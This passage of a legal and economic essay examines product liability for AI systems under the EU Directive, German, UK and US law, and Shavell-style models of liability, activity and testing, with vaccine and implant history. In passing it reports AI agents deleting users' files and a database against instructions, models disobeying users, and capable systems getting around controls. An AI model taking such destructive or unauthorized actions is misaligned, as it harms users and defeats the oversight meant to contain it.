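Germany has gone further than the Directive requires. German courts can also order third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the woman sued the company that sold the agent, the court could order the developer of the underlying model to disclose its tests. But the developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption of defect. In the earlier example, the rival furniture company that had secretly tested the glue could probably also refuse.

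### Control through updates

The new defense also refers to the period of the manufacturer's control, so it matters how long that control lasts. A company that sells a kettle loses control of it at the sale, but a company that runs an AI agent on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the service.

Suppose a company launches the agent in January 2027, researchers describe the deletion problem in March, and the woman loses her photographs in June. The company could argue that the defect was undiscoverable in January, but it still controlled the agent in March, so it should lose the defense for any later harm. An AI company that constantly updates its model can use the defense only for harm that occurs between the launch and the first accessible evidence of the problem.

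Read literally, the rule might go even further, because the German bill refers to the moment when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. If the company still controls the agent in 2029, a study from 2028 could count against it in a lawsuit over an accident in June 2027. That would be the kind of hindsight liability the New Jersey judges imposed in *Beshada*. A court would probably avoid this by ignoring anything learned after the accident, although neither text clearly requires it to.

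According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government attaches importance to control because manufacturers can still prevent defects after a product has left the factory. This reasoning works for a security hole that an update closes, but less well for alignment, since no update can fix a problem that nobody knows how to solve. But a company that controls an agent can still take away its permission to delete files, or switch it off.

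A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but Article 11(2) rules this out if the defect comes from software under its control or from a missing safety update. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. The manufacturer therefore remains responsible for an agent that learns unsafe behavior from a customer's data. However, the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

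The rules on control create an awkward incentive to release models in a form the company can't update. A company that lets customers download a model may have no way of updating their copies. The relevant state of knowledge for those copies would then be fixed at release, giving the company a longer-lasting defense than a competitor who runs the same model on its own servers and can correct it. A claimant could argue that publishing a corrected version counts as an "ability to supply" updates, but the argument is weaker if no copy ever receives the correction.

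### Is unpredictability a known risk?

Izquierdo Grau argues that AI companies should rarely, if ever, benefit from the defense. In his view, every product that incorporates AI carries a risk of unpredictable behavior, so the risk is implicit, not unknown.

He also argues that the behavior is less unpredictable than it seems, since a self-driving car, for example, chooses what to do using data from its own journeys and from other cars in the fleet. This part of his case is weaker, because language models also depend on data, and the chatbot that Betley and colleagues trained on bad code still surprised them. But his conclusion doesn't depend on it. If people can predict the behavior, the company could have discovered the defect, and if everyone knows that they can't, the company has knowingly sold an unpredictable product.

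This argument is neat, but it has the same weakness as the very broad description, because knowing that a product may do something unexpected is different from knowing what is wrong with it. Izquierdo Grau's other argument, about control through updates, is stronger because it doesn't depend on how a court describes the defect.

An expert group that the European Commission asked to study liability for new technologies took a similar position in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). It recommended that producers of these technologies not have the defense, reasoning that it should be unavailable where people could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. This comes very close to making the broad description a rule of law.

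European legislators did not adopt the recommendation. The 2024 Directive keeps the defense for both software and physical goods. AI companies can argue that, since legislators were advised to remove the defense for AI and kept it, judges should not remove it by describing every AI defect as a known tendency to misbehave. This argument is good against the broadest descriptions but weak against one as specific as "agents sometimes delete things that users want to keep", because that description leaves the defense available for dangers that nobody has reported.

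Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas (2020), writing about automated vehicles, expected the defense to "play a key role", especially for learning algorithms, despite its very high requirements. They suggested weighing the seriousness of the risk against the product's benefits and the cost of a safer one. Izquierdo Grau replies that the cost of a safer algorithm may help to decide whether the vehicle is defective, but is irrelevant to whether anyone could have discovered the defect. The wording of the defense supports him. Their approach would also bring back the cost calculation that separates negligence from the European rule.

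Member states could settle the matter themselves, because Article 18 lets them adopt new measures that exclude the defense for specific categories of products. Izquierdo Grau thought it essential that states be able to use this power for AI. The rule could then differ from country to country. None of the law firms' surveys mentions a state that has singled out AI in this way.

In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules. The Commission has withdrawn its earlier proposal for such rules, which concerned fault-based claims and would not have changed the defense.

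### Which states are ready

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and member states must change their laws by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 states in late summer. The table follows that survey but moves Germany, which published its act on October 27, into the first row.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
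| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

In November Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicted that many states would miss the deadline. An injured person can't normally rely on a directive against a private company, so in those states she would have to use the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows, but they may find it hard to interpret an older definition of a product to include software.

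Most states that have taken a position will let AI companies use the defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Croatia, Cyprus and Slovakia have chosen to keep it, in addition to the countries mentioned earlier. If Finland carries out its proposals, the woman with the lost photographs would not need to argue there about how to describe the defect, because the company would be liable even if the defect was undiscoverable on any description.

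The United Kingdom is considering similar changes. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposes in *Product liability* to treat AI systems as products and to keep the existing defenses, with updates for digital products. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) confirms that these include the development-risk defense. It also describes an unusual proposal for cases in which proof is exceptionally difficult. The defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. An AI company that cannot explain its own model might prefer the first option. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

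### Autonomy and foreseeability in American law

American courts normally ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. This favors describing the risk broadly. A company that could foresee the deletion of files against a user's wishes would not escape liability because it failed to foresee a full disk.

But a company's knowledge of a danger has different consequences in the two systems. In most American states, the company has to warn buyers, and a clear warning that the agent may delete important files would probably defeat a claim that it failed to warn them. Under the European Directive, such a warning is only one of the circumstances a court considers in deciding what safety people are entitled to expect. A few lines in a long system card would be a poor warning in either system, because hardly any users read system cards.

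Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company that sold the woman her agent therefore can't simply blame the agent. But the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

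Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. As introduced, its design rule resembles the third *Restatement*, since the claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products, but it would still excuse a developer whose system had no safer alternative.

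The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided what the company could have foreseen.

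The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that the company's own monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. OpenAI has argued, among other things, that he used ChatGPT in ways it could not foresee. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That statement came four months after his death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew while he was alive, but it would be powerful evidence of that knowledge in a case about a later user. It is also usefully specific, because it identifies both a kind of failure and the conditions that make it more likely.

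### "No safer design exists"

In states that follow the third *Restatement*, an AI company could admit that it knew its model sometimes disobeyed instructions and still argue that the design was not defective because nobody knows how to build a model that always obeys.

This defense is weaker than it sounds. The claimant only has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, not that a perfectly aligned agent was possible. For example, an agent could ask for confirmation before deleting files, or move them to a folder where the user can recover them. After its agent deleted the database, Replit announced a similar change that did not require solving alignment. It began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

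The company might object that an agent that keeps asking for permission is a different product. Buyers want an agent so they can let it work unsupervised, just as buyers of the Volkswagen microbus wanted space. This objection might defeat a proposal to confirm every step, but it is unlikely to defeat a proposal to confirm only deletions, which would take the user a few seconds and leave the rest of the agent's autonomy intact.

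The defense is stronger when the dangerous behavior is hard to separate from what makes the model useful. Suppose a model gives subtly false medical advice, no filter can detect it, and every model of similar ability does the same. The only safer alternative might be a less capable model. A court that followed the microbus case might refuse to compare the more capable model with the less capable one. The claimant would then have to argue that the product should not have been sold at all, which rarely succeeds.

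Claimants could also try to avoid the design rules by alleging a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the intended design. Some AI developers publish documents that describe how they intend their models to behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. If the document says the model should follow a user's instructions and the model does not, the claimant can argue that it departs from the maker's specification. If that argument succeeded, the company could not escape liability by showing that it did not know of the risk or that no safer design existed.

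The fact that every copy of the model is identical doesn't settle the matter, because a factory that uses the wrong steel for a whole production run makes a whole run of defective products. The developer's better reply is that a blueprint specifies how to make the product, whereas the *Model Spec* describes what the developer hopes training will achieve. On that view the model is exactly what the training process produces, and the complaint is about its design. I expect most judges would accept this reply, though the Texas jury in Ledesma's case would have been asked a similar question about Ford's specifications.

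### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Developers would then be strictly liable for the resulting harm, without proof that the system was defective. He also supports punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

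His argument starts from the limits of negligence. A negligence claimant usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to align an advanced system, a catastrophe could happen even if the developer took every precaution anyone could name. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities is meant to address the danger that remains after reasonable care.

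Weil's opponents can argue that the catastrophic risk is too speculative to count as foreseeable and highly significant, as the third *Restatement* requires. Judges know how dangerous dynamite is, but experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a disaster at all. A judge would have to take a side in that dispute before any disaster happened, or wait for one. The 2026 incidents make it easier to show that some risk remains even when developers take reasonable care, but an unauthorized break-in is much less serious than the harms that concern Weil most.

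An abnormally dangerous activity must also not be in common usage. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, which seems to defeat Weil's argument on this point. His supporters can answer that only a few companies train the most advanced models, just as only a few people blast even though everyone uses tunnels. But few companies run power lines, and American courts have still generally not treated ordinary electricity supply as abnormally dangerous. The answer may again depend on how courts define the activity, since "training a frontier model" is much rarer than "providing AI".

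In *American Cyanamid*, Judge Posner rejected strict liability because care could have prevented the leak. An AI developer can likewise argue that confirmations, restricted permissions and monitoring can prevent harm, and that negligence law already deals with companies that omit them. This argument is convincing when a system deletes photographs, but less so when the system is capable enough to get around those controls.

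Even if courts accepted Weil's argument, the rule against claims by people who seek a benefit from the activity could exclude the woman who bought the agent. The doctrine fits strangers better, such as a hospital whose systems fail because someone else's agent attacked them. Unlike the European Directive, it doesn't exclude organizations as claimants.

A developer who proves in a design case that no known method could have made its model safe also provides evidence for a claim of this kind.

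## Whether liability stops or limits deployment

A company whose defenses all fail still pays only after someone is hurt, so liability keeps a dangerous product off the market only if the seller expects to pay and changes its plans as a result. When no precaution works, the seller can only decide whether to sell the product and how much to sell.

### Care and activity level

A person can reduce a risk by taking more care or by doing less of whatever creates it. The economist Shavell (1980) explained this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, using the term *activity level* for how much of a risky activity someone carries on. A driver's speed is a matter of care, and his mileage is his activity level.

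Suppose a careful drive across town carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian, and the injury would cost the pedestrian $50,000. Each trip then costs pedestrians 50 cents on average. A driver values the trip at 30 cents. Under negligence he owes nothing as long as he drives carefully, so he goes. Under strict liability he would expect to pay 50 cents in damages, more than the trip is worth to him, so he stays home.

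In the simplest version of Shavell's model, society's gain from driving is *a(x, y) − y·l(x)*, where *a* is the driver's benefit from making *y* trips with care *x*, and *l(x)* is the expected accident loss per trip. Strict liability makes the driver pay *y·l(x)*, so the choices that are best for him are also best for society. Under negligence he takes due care and then makes as many trips as he likes, because other people bear the accident losses.

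If no precaution works, *l* is the same whatever *x* is, and only the number of trips matters. A negligence rule then has no effect on the driver, but strict liability still gives him a reason to drive less.

Under strict liability, taxi fares would also cover the cost of injured pedestrians, so fewer people would take taxis.

The argument for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers rather than outsiders. Someone who knows that restaurant meals occasionally cause food poisoning takes that risk into account, and will eat out about as often as she should even under negligence. If she underestimates the risk, she will eat out too often, and strict liability corrects this by raising the price of the meal. Pedestrians do not buy the taxi rides that endanger them, so their knowledge of the risk does not reduce the number of rides.

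### A release worth $100 million

Suppose a firm would earn $100 million by releasing an AI system that might cause an accident costing outsiders $800 million, and no precaution would make the accident less likely.

| Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Strict liability | Negligence, or strict liability with a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | The firm releases, and pays the victims if the accident happens | The firm releases, and the victims bear the loss |
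| 15% | $120 million | The firm does not release | The firm releases, and the victims bear the loss |

At 10% the firm still expects to be $20 million ahead after paying for the harm, so it deploys the system, and there strict liability changes who pays for an accident but not how likely it is. At 15% the firm would expect to lose $20 million, so it keeps the system off the market.

Without a defense, the firm would release the system only if the probability of harm were below 12.5%, the point at which expected harm equals its earnings. Below that threshold, a defense changes only who bears the loss, but above it, the defense leads the firm to release a system it would otherwise have held back. With the defense, the firm would release even at 40%, when the expected harm is $320 million.

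The American argument that no safer design existed fits this example best. The development-risk defense fits badly, because a firm that can put the chance of an accident at 15% already knows of the danger. If a defect is undiscoverable, the firm has no probability to put in the table and must either ignore the danger or guess from how often similar products have gone wrong. A country like Finland, which does not allow the development-risk defense, will therefore discourage such releases only as far as firms worry about dangers they can't identify.

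Strict liability can also limit a release without stopping it. Suppose that, in the 15% case, the firm could earn $30 million by selling only to the tenth of its customers who value the system most. If the risk falls in proportion, the chance of an accident is 1.5% and the expected harm is $12 million. The firm would then choose the small release, for an expected profit of $18 million.

Shavell's model assumes that losses rise in proportion to activity. This is reasonable for an agent that sometimes deletes folders, since each user adds about the same small risk, but not for a system that could do all its damage from a single copy.

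### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the firm's earnings are the whole benefit of the release and that nobody else would release a similar system. It assumes that the firm knows the chance of an accident and treats a 10% chance of losing $800 million the same as a certain loss of $80 million. It also assumes that victims can prove their claims, courts award the full $800 million, and the firm can pay it.

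Suppose the system would earn the firm $100 million and also bring $50 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, such as patients cured by a discovery that one of its users made. The total benefit of $150 million exceeds the expected harm at a 15% chance of an accident, but under strict liability the firm still won't release. Strict liability therefore blocks worthwhile releases whenever the chance of an accident is between 12.5% and 18.75%. Negligence allows these releases, but it also allows every release above 18.75%, where the expected harm exceeds the total benefit.

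Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that the government should pay for such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. He considers it a badly targeted subsidy to let developers escape the cost of the harm they cause. In the example, that subsidy would be worth most to the firm with the most dangerous system. A payment of $50 million would get the system released at 15% but not at 20%. But someone would have to estimate the $50 million, and a legislature would have to spend it.

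Firms can also misjudge the risk. If the true chance is 15% but the firm believes it is 5%, it expects to pay $40 million and releases the model. To address this, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that can't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, can't deploy. An insurer's estimate deserves weight because the insurer loses its own money if it is too optimistic. But it would have to rely on much the same evidence as the developer, and the developer produces most of it.

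Errors in firms' estimates don't cancel out when several firms could release similar systems. If ten firms make honest estimates scattered around the true figure of 15%, the firm with the lowest estimate will probably go ahead. Strict liability lets each firm decide separately, so in practice the most optimistic firm determines whether such a system is released.

A rival under the same law faces the same liability, so the more serious problem is a rival that the law can't reach. If such a rival releases an equally dangerous system, the first firm has given up $100 million, and outsiders face the same 15% risk but have nobody they can successfully sue. Product liability partly addresses this because it applies wherever a product is sold, and European law also makes importers liable. But the victims may live in a country where nobody sold the system.

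Weil accepts that liability alone does not solve this problem. He suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. He also describes harm that no court could trace to its source. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures people, the victims have no realistic claim against Meta.

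### Can releasing a product be negligent?

In principle, negligence law could also stop the release at 15%. Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and staying off the market is a precaution that always works. In the example, it costs the firm $100 million, which is less than the expected harm at 15% but more than the expected harm at 10%, so only the release at 15% would be negligent. A court that applied the test to the release itself would stop the same releases as strict liability would, but victims of a release at 10% would get no compensation.

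Courts seldom ask whether an activity should have been done at all. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* observes that they will consider whether a driver was speeding, but not whether his trip was worth the risk to other people.

Shavell thought that courts avoid judging how much of an activity people should engage in because they would do it badly. A judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and would often lack the evidence. Courts do sometimes consider activity when the answer is obvious. For example, if someone moves next door to an existing nuisance and then complains about it, a court may hold the move against him.

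A product release is easier to judge than a driver's mileage, because it is one decision made on a known date by a company that keeps records. But even if an internal memo puts the chance of an $800 million accident at 15%, a claimant trying to prove negligence also needs to show the product's value to everyone who would have used it, which is no easier to measure than the right output for an industry. The jury would also have to decide, from a single accident, whether the chance had really been 15% and not 10%. Under strict liability the court needs neither figure, because the firm weighs the risk against the value before the release.

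Judges are also reluctant to find the release negligent because that would condemn every sale of the product. American courts usually let legislatures decide whether a product should be sold at all, as the cases on category liability show.

But the boundary between care and activity is not fixed. Shavell points out that the level of activity matters only because courts leave it out of the standard of due care. A claim that a developer should not have released a system sounds like an objection to activity. Claims that it should have tested the system for another six months, started with 1,000 users or withdrawn the system after the first 50 complaints sound like objections to care, although each demands less activity for a while. A person injured by a misaligned system would do better with one of the claims about care, but she would have to show that the delay would have prevented her injury.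 That is difficult if six more months of testing would have revealed nothing.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies whether or not the release was reasonable, but it covers only uncommon activities. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls that limit a mistake. The reasoning in his earlier article suggests that the limit is the wrong way round, because a dangerous activity causes more accidents when more people take it up, so there is more to gain from making them take the harm into account.

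### Childhood vaccines

In the example, it is easy to see which releases are worth stopping. Childhood vaccines in the United States in the 1980s show what can happen when the benefits are large and nobody can predict the damages.

The DTP vaccine protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Whooping cough once infected nearly every American child and killed more than 4,000 people a year, most of them infants. After vaccination became routine, the disease killed about 12 people a year. Some parents blamed the vaccine for seizures and lasting disabilities in their children.

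According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), claimants filed nine product liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, the company in the tooth-staining case, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

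Prices also rose. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. He concluded that manufacturers' liability for vaccine injuries left buyers worse off.

Lederle's estimate deserves some suspicion because the company wanted protection and because potential liability can far exceed what courts are likely to award. But the departures are documented, and other manufacturers told Congress they were considering leaving because they could hardly get insurance.

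Comment k already protected sellers of properly made vaccines with proper warnings. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that courts had very rarely held manufacturers liable for defective vaccines.

Manufacturers had reason not to trust the defense, though. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a girl in Texas developed polio after a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. Wyeth had enclosed a warning, but nobody passed it on to her parents. A federal appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure the warning reached them. It also presumed that the parents would have acted on the warning, even though polio was present in the area and no American company made the alternative vaccine between 1968 and 1975. The National Research Council thought a skeptical lawyer could conclude that manufacturers would have to pay no matter what they did.

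Two verdicts in 1984 added to the worry. According to *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, both rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different.

The manufacturers faced liability that nobody could estimate and had a defense that might not work, whereas the firm in the example knows the odds and the size of the bill. A company facing that uncertainty may leave the market even if the harm its product causes is small compared with its sales.

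Liability may also have done little to make the vaccines safer. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that when the FDA already demands more safety testing than liability would induce, liability only raises the price. On Shavell's theory, a higher price can still be useful by keeping people from buying too much of a dangerous product. With vaccines, the risk is that people buy too few, because parents aren't paid for the protection their child's vaccination gives other children. The manufacturers' withdrawal was therefore a loss, as was each vaccination that higher prices prevented.

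### The 1986 Act

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. An injured person files a claim against the government, and an official called a special master normally decides it within 240 days. The claimant never has to prove that the vaccine was defective. A table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they should appear. If the claimant's injury is in the table and began within the listed time, she doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The program pays for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and it pays $250,000 for a death. It also covers the legal costs of reasonable claims that fail.

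A tax on each dose funds the awards, so the price still includes the cost of injuries. Manufacturers no longer have to guess what a jury might award. Claimants can reject the program's decision and sue, but the government told the Supreme Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

In exchange, the Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though" the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. *Bruesewitz* was a dispute over those words. Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, at six months old. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. After the program rejected her claim, her parents sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

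The Court ruled against them by six votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so the word "unavoidable" would cover nothing unless it meant unavoidable for a vaccine of that design. The Act therefore barred all claims about design. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor thought that a side effect was unavoidable only if no feasible alternative would have removed it without making the vaccine less useful or too expensive. She warned that nobody would now ensure that manufacturers kept their designs up to date.

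The same difficulty arose with the Volkswagen microbus, because whether a danger is avoidable depends on which alternatives count. Like the rule in *Brown*, the majority's reading protects even a manufacturer that could have removed the danger. Scalia answered that Congress had left the choice of design to the FDA and a national vaccine program rather than to juries. The Act is therefore a poor precedent for an industry that wants the same protection without a regulator deciding whether its products may be sold.

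### Swine flu

Ten years before the Act, manufacturers had refused to release a vaccine without protection from liability, and their caution looks better in that case. In January 1976 a form of swine flu infected people at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus seemed identical to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and federal officials proposed to vaccinate almost the entire population before winter.

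The manufacturers could not get insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to bear the risk themselves, largely because there was so little time for safety tests. In August Congress passed a law under which injured people would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The program then vaccinated more than 45 million people.

The epidemic never came, but the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder nobody had expected, in about 1 in 100,000 recipients, or about 450 people. A later study put the rate at half that. By the end of 1983 the government had paid claimants more than $73 million, according to the National Research Council.

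In hindsight, nobody should have released the swine flu vaccine, and the prospect of liability would have stopped it if Congress had not stepped in. Congress's decision in August 1976 may still have been reasonable, because officials had to weigh a possible repeat of the 1918 pandemic against side effects no one had seen. But the manufacturers' reluctance was useful evidence of how little anyone knew about the vaccine's safety, and Congress removed that reluctance without being able to supply the missing safety tests.

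The government's payments came to less than $2 per recipient. If manufacturers had known this in advance, they could have added it to the price and sold the vaccine without any special law. They refused to sell without one because they could not tell whether the figure would be $2 or $200.

### Medical implants

The best statistical evidence on withdrawal comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but then found that they were breaking up and the surrounding bone was wearing away. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons to stop implanting them, and in June the company filed for bankruptcy.

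The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. Implant recipients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which were facing lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The lawsuits that had alarmed the suppliers concerned jaw and breast implants, but makers of other implants, such as heart valves and pacemakers, had to stockpile materials or look for replacements.

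Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared the number of successful US patent applications for implants with the number for other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, using data from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' problems would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices.

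The comparison is informative only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together, as they had before 1990. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, and FDA approvals fell similarly. The version that Galasso and Luo published in 2022 reaches the same conclusion. Polymer suppliers' patenting did not fall noticeably, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

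In a simple model from the study, liability can first limit sales and then stop them. Suppose customers value a material at anything from $0 to $1 a unit, spread evenly, and the supplier has no production costs. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of them. If each unit also adds 40 cents of expected legal costs, the best price is 70 cents and only 30% buy. Once the legal costs reach $1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market.

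Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the benefit of avoiding any injuries the devices would have caused, so the figure is not the net loss to society.

The end of Vitek's jaw implant was the right result, although it came too late for people who already had one. The suppliers' withdrawal from other implants was mostly a loss. In the release example, the firm pays for harm that its own product causes, so it can use the payment to judge whether the product is worth selling. DuPont spent $40 million proving that it was not responsible for someone else's product, so that expense was no guide to whether polymers for heart valves were worth their risk.

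In 1998 Congress exempted from liability suppliers that take no part in designing or making implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later, but the evidence linking the recovery to the law is weaker than the evidence on the decline.

Lawsuits against device makers seem to have a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical device firms over time. After lawsuits over one type of device, the defendants and other firms selling it introduced fewer new products of that type. Introductions of other types of device did not decline, patenting did not slow, and the firms appeared to develop safer devices.

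Galasso and Luo expect the problem with suppliers to recur in artificial intelligence, where large companies sell general-purpose inputs to many small firms that may go bankrupt when claims arrive. A developer that licenses its model to hundreds of start-ups might refuse to serve the ones that work in medicine. Patients may be better off without those apps if the model itself gives false medical advice that nobody can detect. But if the developer refuses only because it fears ten years of legal fees over a start-up's badly designed app, patients lose the useful apps along with the bad ones.

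## Whether liability pays for safety research

A firm that expects to pay for accidents can also look for ways to remove the danger. The New Jersey judges in *Beshada* expected liability to push the asbestos industry to spend more on safety research. Critics of the development-risk and state-of-the-art defenses argue that if a company never pays for dangers nobody has discovered, it gains nothing by discovering them, and a discovery may cost it money.

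### What a test is worth

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered someone who can pay a fixed sum, for example for laboratory tests, to learn whether an activity is dangerous. He asked which liability rules would lead that person to buy the information when it is worth buying and then take the right amount of care.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A factory wants to use a new solvent and thinks there is a 50% chance that the fumes are toxic. If they are, they will do $20 million of harm to the neighbors. A small filter costs $1 million and would cut that harm to $4 million. A large filter costs $2.8 million and would cut it to $1 million.

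If nobody can find out whether the fumes are toxic, the small filter is the best choice. It costs $1 million and leaves $2 million of expected harm, for a total of $3 million, compared with $3.3 million for the large filter. If the factory tests the fumes first, it can fit the large filter when they are toxic, at a total cost of $3.8 million, and no filter when they are harmless, for an average of $1.9 million. The test is worth $1.1 million to the factory and its neighbors together.

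| Rule | Factory's expected cost without a test | Factory's expected cost after a free test | Value of the test to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3 million | $1.9 million | $1.1 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the factory knew | $1 million | $1.4 million | −$0.4 million |
| Negligence, judged by what turned out to be true | $2.8 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

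Under strict liability, the factory pays for both the filter and the harm, so the test is worth as much to the factory as to society as a whole. Shavell concluded that strict liability gives the right incentives for research and care.

Under negligence, a factory that takes due care pays only for its filter. If the court judges the factory by what it knew, it needs only the small filter as long as it hasn't run the test. Running the test gives it an even chance of having to buy the large filter, at an average cost of $1.4 million, so it would be better off refusing the test even if it were free.

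The last rule has the opposite fault. It requires the factory to have installed the large filter if the fumes turn out to be toxic, so without a test the factory buys the large filter to be safe. The test is worth $1.4 million to the factory, which would therefore pay $1.3 million for information worth only $1.1 million.

Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, describe two negligence rules that Shavell found to work as well as strict liability. One holds a factory to the precautions it would have taken after running every test worth running. The other adds liability for skipping such a test. Both require a court to work out which tests were worth their cost. The reasonable-testing rule in the third *Restatement* comes close to the first rule.

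The European defense does not reward a company for skipping a test that already exists, but critics are right that it discourages inventing new ones. A company is protected from claims over a danger it does not suspect and has no way to detect. If it pays to develop a test that reveals the danger, it loses the defense for any affected product it sells from then on.

### Hindsight and care

In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (working paper 1997, article 1998), Ben-Shahar examined what happens when courts judge a design by information gained only through the product's use, citing the asbestos cases as a prominent example. In his model, a manufacturer unsure how dangerous its product is can run more tests before the sale or add safety measures before or after it.

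Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a finding that hindsight negligence and state-of-the-art negligence can each lead manufacturers to take too much care or too little. However, a state-of-the-art rule does give them the right incentive to fit safety devices before the sale.

The solvent example shows how a hindsight standard can lead to too much care. A factory that hasn't tested the solvent buys the large filter, even though the small one is the better choice on the available evidence, because meeting the standard also frees it from liability for any harm the filter doesn't prevent.

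The *Beshada* judges were right that judging products in hindsight would make companies investigate more. They did not consider that it might make companies investigate too much, or spend too much on precautions against dangers that turn out not to exist. This waste would have been small for asbestos, but it could be large for an industry with thousands of harmless products.

### When knowledge is expensive

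Some real companies have behaved like the factory that refuses a free test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They found that the way Japan governed the industry encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted while companies complied with formal procedures.

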